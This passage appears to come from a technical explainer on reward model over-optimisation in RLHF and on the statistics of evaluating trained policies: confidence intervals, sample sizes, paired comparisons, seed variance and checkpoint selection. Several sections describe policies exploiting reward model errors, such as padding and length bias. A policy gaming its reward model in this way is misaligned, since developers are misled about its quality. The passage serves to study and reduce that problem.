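Wang and colleagues used less compute-intensive techniques to stabilise GRPO with their 7-billion-parameter reward model. All three runs in the table used a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), and each row shows the best checkpoint before the run collapsed.

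| Technique | Training step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard with style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Every response counts equally | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Every response counts equally, with reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The second row differs from the first in how GRPO averages its loss. In a batch with one response of 100 tokens and another of 900, the longer response supplies 90% of the loss if every token counts equally, but only half if GRPO first averages within each response. Wang and colleagues found that averaging within responses helped suppress large increases in response length when a run showed signs of collapse.

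Reward shaping limits the effect of outlier scores. For each group of responses to a prompt, it subtracts the mean score, divides by the standard deviation and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Suppose seven of eight responses score 0 and the eighth mistakenly scores 10. After the division, the eighth is 3.0 above the others, and the hyperbolic tangent reduces that gap to about 1.35.

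Shaping does not change the order of the responses, so the faulty response still receives the highest reward. It can limit a rare, large error but cannot correct a consistent bias towards padding. This may be why the longer run with shaping raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score but lowered the style-controlled one. Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from the change in averaging, which raised the style-controlled score by 3.5 points.

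With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the techniques were unnecessary. A run with all of them scored 89.1 on Arena-Hard with style control, and a run with none of them, not even the KL penalty, scored 89.4. Those runs also used a different and much stronger policy, so the larger reward model may not be the only reason they were stable.

### Keeping scores centred during reward model training

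Other methods change how the reward model learns. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation partly to the Bradley–Terry loss. This loss always falls when the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses widens, so training keeps pushing apart the hidden states from which the model computes those scores. The hidden states then vary widely in magnitude, and unfamiliar responses can receive extreme scores.

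Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds one term to the loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

The average covers both responses in every pair. The term costs almost nothing to compute, because training already produces the scores.

The paper's explanation of why this works uses the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. That gradient pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size, which would restrain outliers directly. But the term above depends only on the batch average, so a batch with scores of 10 and −10, which average zero, incurs no penalty. Any effect on outliers must therefore be indirect, although this doesn't invalidate the measured results.

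In one experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO against 3-billion-parameter reward models. The gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the regularised one.

Hong and colleagues also trained a regularised 8-billion-parameter reward model and compared it with a public one built from the same base model and preference data. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.4% after training with the public model and 9.0% with the regularised one, and its responses were 39% shorter with the regularised model. The policy started at 2.6%, so reinforcement learning with either reward model produced most of the gain. Hong and colleagues did not train the public model, so other differences in training may have contributed to the result.

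Stronger regularisation also raised accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. For policy training, the researchers chose a middle setting, which scored 52.1% on hard pairs and 85.0% on easy ones.

Within each model family, the method's benefit grew with reward model size, even though small reward models need it most. It is still worth trying with a small reward model because it requires so few resources.

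### Refreshing the reward model

To refresh a reward model, a developer samples responses from the current policy, asks people to compare them, retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs, and resumes PPO. The new comparisons cover the text the reward model must now score, including any responses that exploit its errors.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that once the policy's responses differ from the training data, the estimate of the reward model's parameters is inconsistent, so it need not approach the right values however much old data the developer adds. The updates to the policy are then wrong too. A small reward model is likely to be especially vulnerable because it cannot fit human preferences well everywhere, and training makes it fit best on the kinds of responses that are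 common in its data.

Ackermann and colleagues' own method needs no new labels. It repeatedly retrains the reward model on the existing preference pairs, using importance weights that give more influence to responses the current policy is more likely to write. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task, for example, answers with lists made up 8% of the preference data but 50% of the policy's output. To match this change, the weights would be 50/8 = 6.25 for answers with lists and 50/92 = 0.54 for the rest. The method did significantly better than standard RLHF on summarisation and chat tasks.

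Reweighting reduces the effective sample size to approximately (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an example's weight. With the weights for lists, 10,000 examples would carry about as much information as 2,900 unweighted ones. The effective size shrinks quickly if the weights are based on whole responses instead of one feature. At a KL distance of 20 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 485 million (e^20) times as probable as it was at the start. The old data will hardly ever contain similar responses, and reweighting can't add them.

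Fresh labels fill that gap, but having people provide them is a much larger burden than the compute for retraining. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 10,000 pairs of 500-token responses takes about 0.005 petaflop/s-days, while InstructGPT's largest reinforcement learning run took 60. Each label also becomes less informative as the policy's responses grow more alike. After the reward model is retrained, the value model has to adjust, because it learned to predict the old reward model's scores.

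The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. If nearly all of the policy's answers contain lists, both responses in a new pair usually will too, and the reward model can't learn from the label whether people wanted a list. Pairing some new responses with ones from an earlier policy that used fewer lists lets the reward model learn to penalise lists when people don't want them.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls the mismatch between preference data and the current policy a major bottleneck. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that most other remedies let the policy keep exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. It proposes lightweight updates to the reward model during training, using information from the policy.

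The most direct evidence on refreshing the reward model comes from experiments in which a gold model supplied the labels. Razin and colleagues found that training reward models on the policy's own responses made them more accurate on those responses. Wolf and colleagues found that repeated relabelling reduced over-optimisation, with diminishing gains. The gold models' labels were consistent and cost little. Human labellers disagree more and cost more, so a developer who relies on them may reach the point of diminishing returns sooner.

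## What a small set of test prompts can show

A developer who changes the reward model's size, or tries a remedy for over-optimisation, has to check whether the policy improved. Usually, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and a person or a strong language model judges which answer is better. If the new policy wins on 60 of 100 prompts, that is barely enough to rule out chance.

### Sixty wins out of a hundred

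A confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that are compatible with a result. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, contains every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of prompts. The square root is the standard error, the typical gap between the observed and true rates. The factor 1.96 makes the interval contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

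If a new policy wins 60 of 100 comparisons with the old one, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 50.2% to 69.1%. This just excludes 50%, but two equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven 5.7% of the time. The new policy could be far better than the old one or almost the same.

To plan a test, a developer needs to know how many prompts would reveal an improvement of a given size. The usual standard is 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level. For a true win rate of p, this takes about

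n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Chance of at least 60 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 54% |
| 55% | 780 | 18% |
| 52% | 4,900 | 7% |

Halving the distance between the true win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect a difference. A test that is too small also exaggerates the improvements it does detect. With 100 prompts, a result needs about 60 wins to be significant, so if the true win rate is 55%, every significant improvement looks at least twice as large as it is.

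These numbers apply when the prompts are independent and there are no ties. If a judge calls a third of the comparisons ties and the developer excludes them, the developer needs about 285 prompts to get 190 usable verdicts.

Many published intervals use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions.

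Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. These intervals are least reliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow on small tests.

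| Result | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

The choice of interval formula makes little difference for a win rate near 50% on 100 prompts. But when a policy passes all 20 prompts in a safety test, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width.

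Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the true rate and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, 60 wins in 100 give about a 98% probability that the new policy is better. The new policy is therefore probably better, but the wide interval shows that the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

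### More prompts or more responses to each prompt

Even if the judge were perfect, the measured win rate would vary for two reasons. Another set of prompts might suit the new policy better or worse, and the policies might write different responses if they answered the same prompts again. With n prompts and k independent comparisons per prompt, the variance of the measured win rate is

variance = B/n + W/(nk)

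where B is the variance between prompts in the chance of winning, and W is the average variance of the outcome on a single prompt. More comparisons per prompt shrink only the second term.

In Miller's worked example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. The table applies these values to win rates.

| Prompts | Comparisons per prompt | Total comparisons | Standard error |
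|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 3.1 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1.3 points |

With 100 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 2.9 points, however many responses the policies write. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the standard error is smallest when every comparison uses a new prompt, because this minimises the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Treating 1,600 comparisons on 100 prompts as independent would understate the standard error by more than half.

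Sampling more responses to each prompt can still be worthwhile when new prompts are hard to find. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on common benchmarks. When both models answered the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually added more noise to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions did.

In one example, two models trained from the same checkpoint attempted SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from the randomness of the answers, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total error by about three-quarters. Two policies that share a starting point and differ only in their reward model may well show similar proportions. Even then, 3,600 tasks with one answer each would give about half the variance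 of 100 tasks with 36 answers each.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a policy's responses less random, is not a good substitute for averaging several answers per question. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If it always gives its likelier answer, W falls to zero but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for one ordinary answer per question, and averaging several answers per question can no longer reduce it. The test would also measure a policy that behaves differently from the one users will get.

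### Comparing policies on the same prompts

A judge that compares two responses to the same prompt automatically controls for the prompt's difficulty. Benchmarks that score each policy separately do this only if the developer compares the scores prompt by prompt.

Suppose two policies answer the same 200 questions. Both are right on 110 and both are wrong on 60. Only the first is right on another 20, and only the second is right on the remaining 10, so their accuracies are 65% and 60%.

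Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.8 points for their difference. The paired calculation gives 2.7 points, because it uses the difference on each question, which is zero on 170 of them. The 95% interval for the 5-point difference is about −4 to 14 points with the first method and about 0 to 10 points with the second.

In general, the variance of the difference is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)) / n

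where Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the two policies' scores across prompts, and Cov(A, B), their covariance, is positive when both policies tend to find the same prompts easy. Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions if both sets of scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. That estimate uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences, but the stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. The corrected requirement is about 730 questions.

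Using pairing and averaging together makes it possible to detect much smaller differences than using either alone. According to Wang, two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

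Published tables usually give only the two accuracies. Wang found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is typically close to the standard error of a single model's accuracy. On 500 questions at around 50% accuracy, that is about 2.2 points, so a difference below 4 or 5 points is weak evidence that one policy is better.

### Prompts that resemble each other

A large test set can contain little independent information, for example if a developer writes ten versions of each request or takes many prompts from one long conversation. A policy that handles one version badly will probably handle the others badly too.

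Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of school mathematics problems by changing details in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on each set. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates.

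The survey formula for clustered preference data also applies to test prompts. If the correlation between problems from the same template is 0.74, 100 problems in clusters of ten are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 13, independent problems. The measured effect was even larger because the comparison set used a large share of the available templates, so it varied less from draw to draw than 100 templates from an unlimited supply would.

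In the ten-template design, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the clustering, contained the full benchmark's score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates give a poor estimate of how much templates differ. Qiu got better results by taking the correlation from earlier tests on other questions.

The effect can also be mild. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. Developers therefore have to measure the correlation for the kind of prompts they use, and report the number of sources as well as prompts.

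Careful selection can partly make up for a small number of questions. With its best strategy, *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 100 curated questions with an average error below 2%. Another strategy in the paper selects questions whose results predict the results on many others. Those patterns may not hold for a model specialised in one domain, which can make the strategy unreliable. The same could happen with a policy that PPO has pushed towards a reward model's quirks.

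### Errors that more prompts cannot remove

Judges make both random and systematic mistakes. Random mistakes make the difference between two policies look smaller. If a judge picks the worse response 20% of the time, whichever policy wrote it, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. Telling 56% from 50% takes about 540 prompts, compared with about 190 for telling 60% from 50%, but with enough prompts the test still identifies the better policy.

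Systematic bias in the judge is more dangerous than sampling error. If the judge and a small reward model are both biased toward long answers, adding prompts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the win rate.

Training runs also vary with the random seed, which determines, among other things, the order of the prompts and the responses the policy samples. Early differences can grow as training continues. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, two of the four PPO runs at 1 billion parameters ended in degenerate summaries, so a developer who had made only one run could have reported either a success or a collapse.

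Suppose the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a developer compares one run using a small reward model with one using a large reward model, variation between runs alone gives the difference a standard error of 2.8 points, even with a million test prompts. Five runs of each size reduce it to 1.3 points. A confidence interval based on prompts can show only whether one finished policy is better than another, but to choose a reward model size, the developer needs to know what would happen if they trained again.

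Plotting scores throughout training doesn't show how results would vary with other questions, because every checkpoint is tested on the same ones. Wang describes two training runs in which one model stayed ahead on SWE-bench Verified at every step. In a paired analysis with one answer per task, the lead was only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, which is strong evidence of a difference between those two runs, but not between new runs with other seeds.

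### What over-optimisation adds

Quality can rise and then fall during PPO, so developers often test many checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. On average, that score overstates the checkpoint's quality, because a checkpoint is more likely to be chosen when random error has raised its score.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would average about 59%. Checkpoints tested on the same prompts share some of their errors, but even with a correlation of 0.5 the highest score would average about 57%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is best-of-n selection, with checkpoints in place of responses and the test set in place of the reward model.

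Picking the best checkpoint can also bias a comparison between reward model sizes. If one policy needs longer training and has 20 checkpoints while the other has 10, the first has more chances at a lucky score. If all the checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the first policy's best score would be about 1.6 points higher. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it once on another removes this advantage.

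Small tests are also poor at locating the peak. In the earlier illustrative example with the smaller reward model, the gold reward is 1.71 at 10 nats and peaks at 1.79 near 20 nats. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkpoints, detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 1,000 prompts. A developer who can't tell these checkpoints apart may choose the wrong one, but this makes little difference to quality. A later collapse in quality is much easier to detect.

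An average score can also be good when the policy fails badly on a few prompts. If a fault affects a fraction f of prompts, a test of n independently drawn prompts will miss it with probability (1 − f)^n.

| Prompts with the fault | Missed by 50 prompts | Missed by 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 1% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% |

If a fault doesn't appear on any of 50 test prompts, its true frequency could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. Sampling more responses per prompt helps if the fault can occur at random on any prompt, but not if it occurs only on a kind of request that the test set lacks, such as questions in a particular language.

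Common faults are much easier to find. If a fault affects a fifth of a policy's responses, there is only about a 1% chance that a sample of twenty will contain no example of it. Someone reading a few stories side by side would quickly notice if the policy opened nearly every one with the same line.

A developer can find rare faults more easily by choosing which responses to check instead of sampling them at random. The policy generates responses to thousands of prompts, and people read those with the highest reward or the largest disagreement between the reward model and another judge. This selection gives a distorted estimate of how often faults occur, so the developer still needs a random test set.

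None of this helps if the developer scores the test with the reward model that PPO optimised, because that model will overrate the same things in the test as it did in training. Adding prompts would then only make the estimate of the proxy reward more precise.

### Three published results

In the follow-up audit in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons against policies trained with reasoning judges. The 95% Wilson interval for that win rate is 41.7% to 63.1%, so the audit does not show which policies were better. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52.5% from 50% would take about 3,100 prompts.

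With forty prompts per setting, the audit can't detect a small advantage, but it can cast doubt on a very large one. For 4-billion-parameter judges, the audit's interval is 28.5% to 57.8%, below the 69% implied by the gold ratings. For 14-billion-parameter judges, it is 47.0% to 75.8%, below the implied 82%.

The gold ratings are also uncertain: resampling the recorded comparisons gave a 95% interval of 49 to 241 Elo points for the first gap and 128 to 488 for the second. With both sources of error roughly accounted for, the audit and the gold ratings differ by about 2.6 standard errors in the first setting and 1.9 in the second. By the second judge's standards, the gold judge therefore probably overstated the advantage in at least the first setting.

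That judge used different instructions from the gold judge and is no substitute for human readers. It compared each pair of responses once, in random order, and did not repeat the comparison with the order reversed. The 80 comparisons contain only 76 different prompts. For each policy, the researchers had also chosen the checkpoint with the highest gold rating. Neither the audit's intervals nor those of the gold ratings account for how results might vary across new training runs.

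Second, Wang and colleagues reported that training with Nemotron-Cascade's 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of the 7-billion one raised the policy's AIME 2025 score by about 3 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In their main results, they averaged AIME scores over 64 attempts per problem. If they did so here too, and success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the problems, random variation between attempts gives the difference between the two policies a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gain could therefore well be real on these 30 problems.

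The gain is less certain to appear on other competition problems. If we assume, for illustration, that the change in success rate varies between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of 30 problems alone gives a standard error of 2.7 points. A 3-point gain would then have an interval from about −2 to 8 points, and more attempts at the same problems would not narrow it.

Training choices also affect AIME scores by a similar amount. With the same policy and the same 7-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues' three stabilisation recipes produced AIME 2025 scores between 51.2% and 53.2%. The runs differed in settings and length, so they do not measure variation between seeds. But scores varied by 2 points with the same reward model, so a 3-point difference is unconvincing on its own. The evidence that the small reward model encouraged longer responses is stronger,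 because the training curves and the style-controlled scores agree.

In a third example, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO to train five very small models (70 to 410 million parameters) on three text collections, giving 15 configurations. They tested each configuration on 200 prompts and found significant reward gains in three and a significant loss in one. The largest gain was 1.36, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 2.10.

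Applying the unpaired formula to the published standard deviations gives the same interval. Both policies presumably answered the same 200 prompts, in which case a paired analysis would probably have given a narrower one. Haque and colleagues state that their intervals come from variation between prompts, not from repeated seeds. The intervals therefore show that a particular trained policy earns a higher reward than its starting point, but not how reliably PPO would produce such a policy.

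Testing 15 configurations also makes a false positive more likely. If PPO had no effect in any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 54%. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 15. The two largest gains and the loss remain significant after this correction, but the smallest significant gain does not.

The more basic weakness is that the reward model used in training also supplied the test scores. Haque and colleagues calculated their win rates from those scores, so a win rate of 59.9% reflects the reward model's scoring, not an independent judge's preferences. The reward model had learned from artificial pairs in which the worse text was cut short, shuffled or matched with the wrong prompt. In all three configurations with significant gains, the PPO policy's word overlap with reference texts fell. Overlap is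 a crude measure of quality, but it does not independently support the gains.

### A design for comparing two reward model sizes

To make a fair comparison, the developer first identifies the smallest difference that would change their decision. If a win rate of 55% would justify the larger reward model's cost, the test needs at least 780 independent prompts, and 1,000 leaves some room for ties. The developer collects about 300 more for choosing checkpoints. Prompts from the same template, conversation or document should go into the same set, and neither set should overlap with the training prompts.

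The developer then trains five reward models of each size on the same preference pairs, using a different seed for each, and runs PPO once against each model. All ten runs start from the same policy and use the same prompts. Repeating only the PPO stage would miss the variation between reward models. If ten runs cost too much, a smaller policy can give a first estimate of how much seeds matter. A single run for each size would allow a comparison of two particular policies but provide little evidence about the effect of size.

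The developer should save checkpoints often and compare the policies at matched KL distances, for example near 5, 20 and 50 nats, because one policy may have moved much further than the other after the same number of steps. This shows which reward model improves the policy more for the same amount of movement. A larger reward model may also let the policy improve for longer, so the developer should separately compare the best checkpoint from each run, chosen on the selection prompts. The developer should name the main comparison before looking at the test scores, to avoid picking the most flattering of several results.

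The judge should come from a different model family than the reward models and should not have been trained on the same preference data. It compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the developer records response lengths to check for padding. People also judge about 200 of the pairs. If they agree with the judge equally often whichever policy wins, the judge's errors mostly add noise. But if the errors favour policies trained with one size of reward model, collecting more automatic verdicts will not correct the result.

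The developer pairs each small-reward-model run with a large-reward-model run and calculates a win rate for each of the five pairs. Suppose the policies trained with the larger reward model win 54%, 58%, 51%, 57% and 55% of comparisons. The average is 55%, with a standard error of 1.2 points from the variation between pairs. All five pairs used the same 1,000 prompts, so the developer must add the error from the choice of prompts, which is 0.9 points if B is 1/12. The combined standard error is √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 points, so the 5-point advantage is 3.3 standard errors. The 1,000 prompts would still have a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand, so people should also read the responses that each reward model scored highest.
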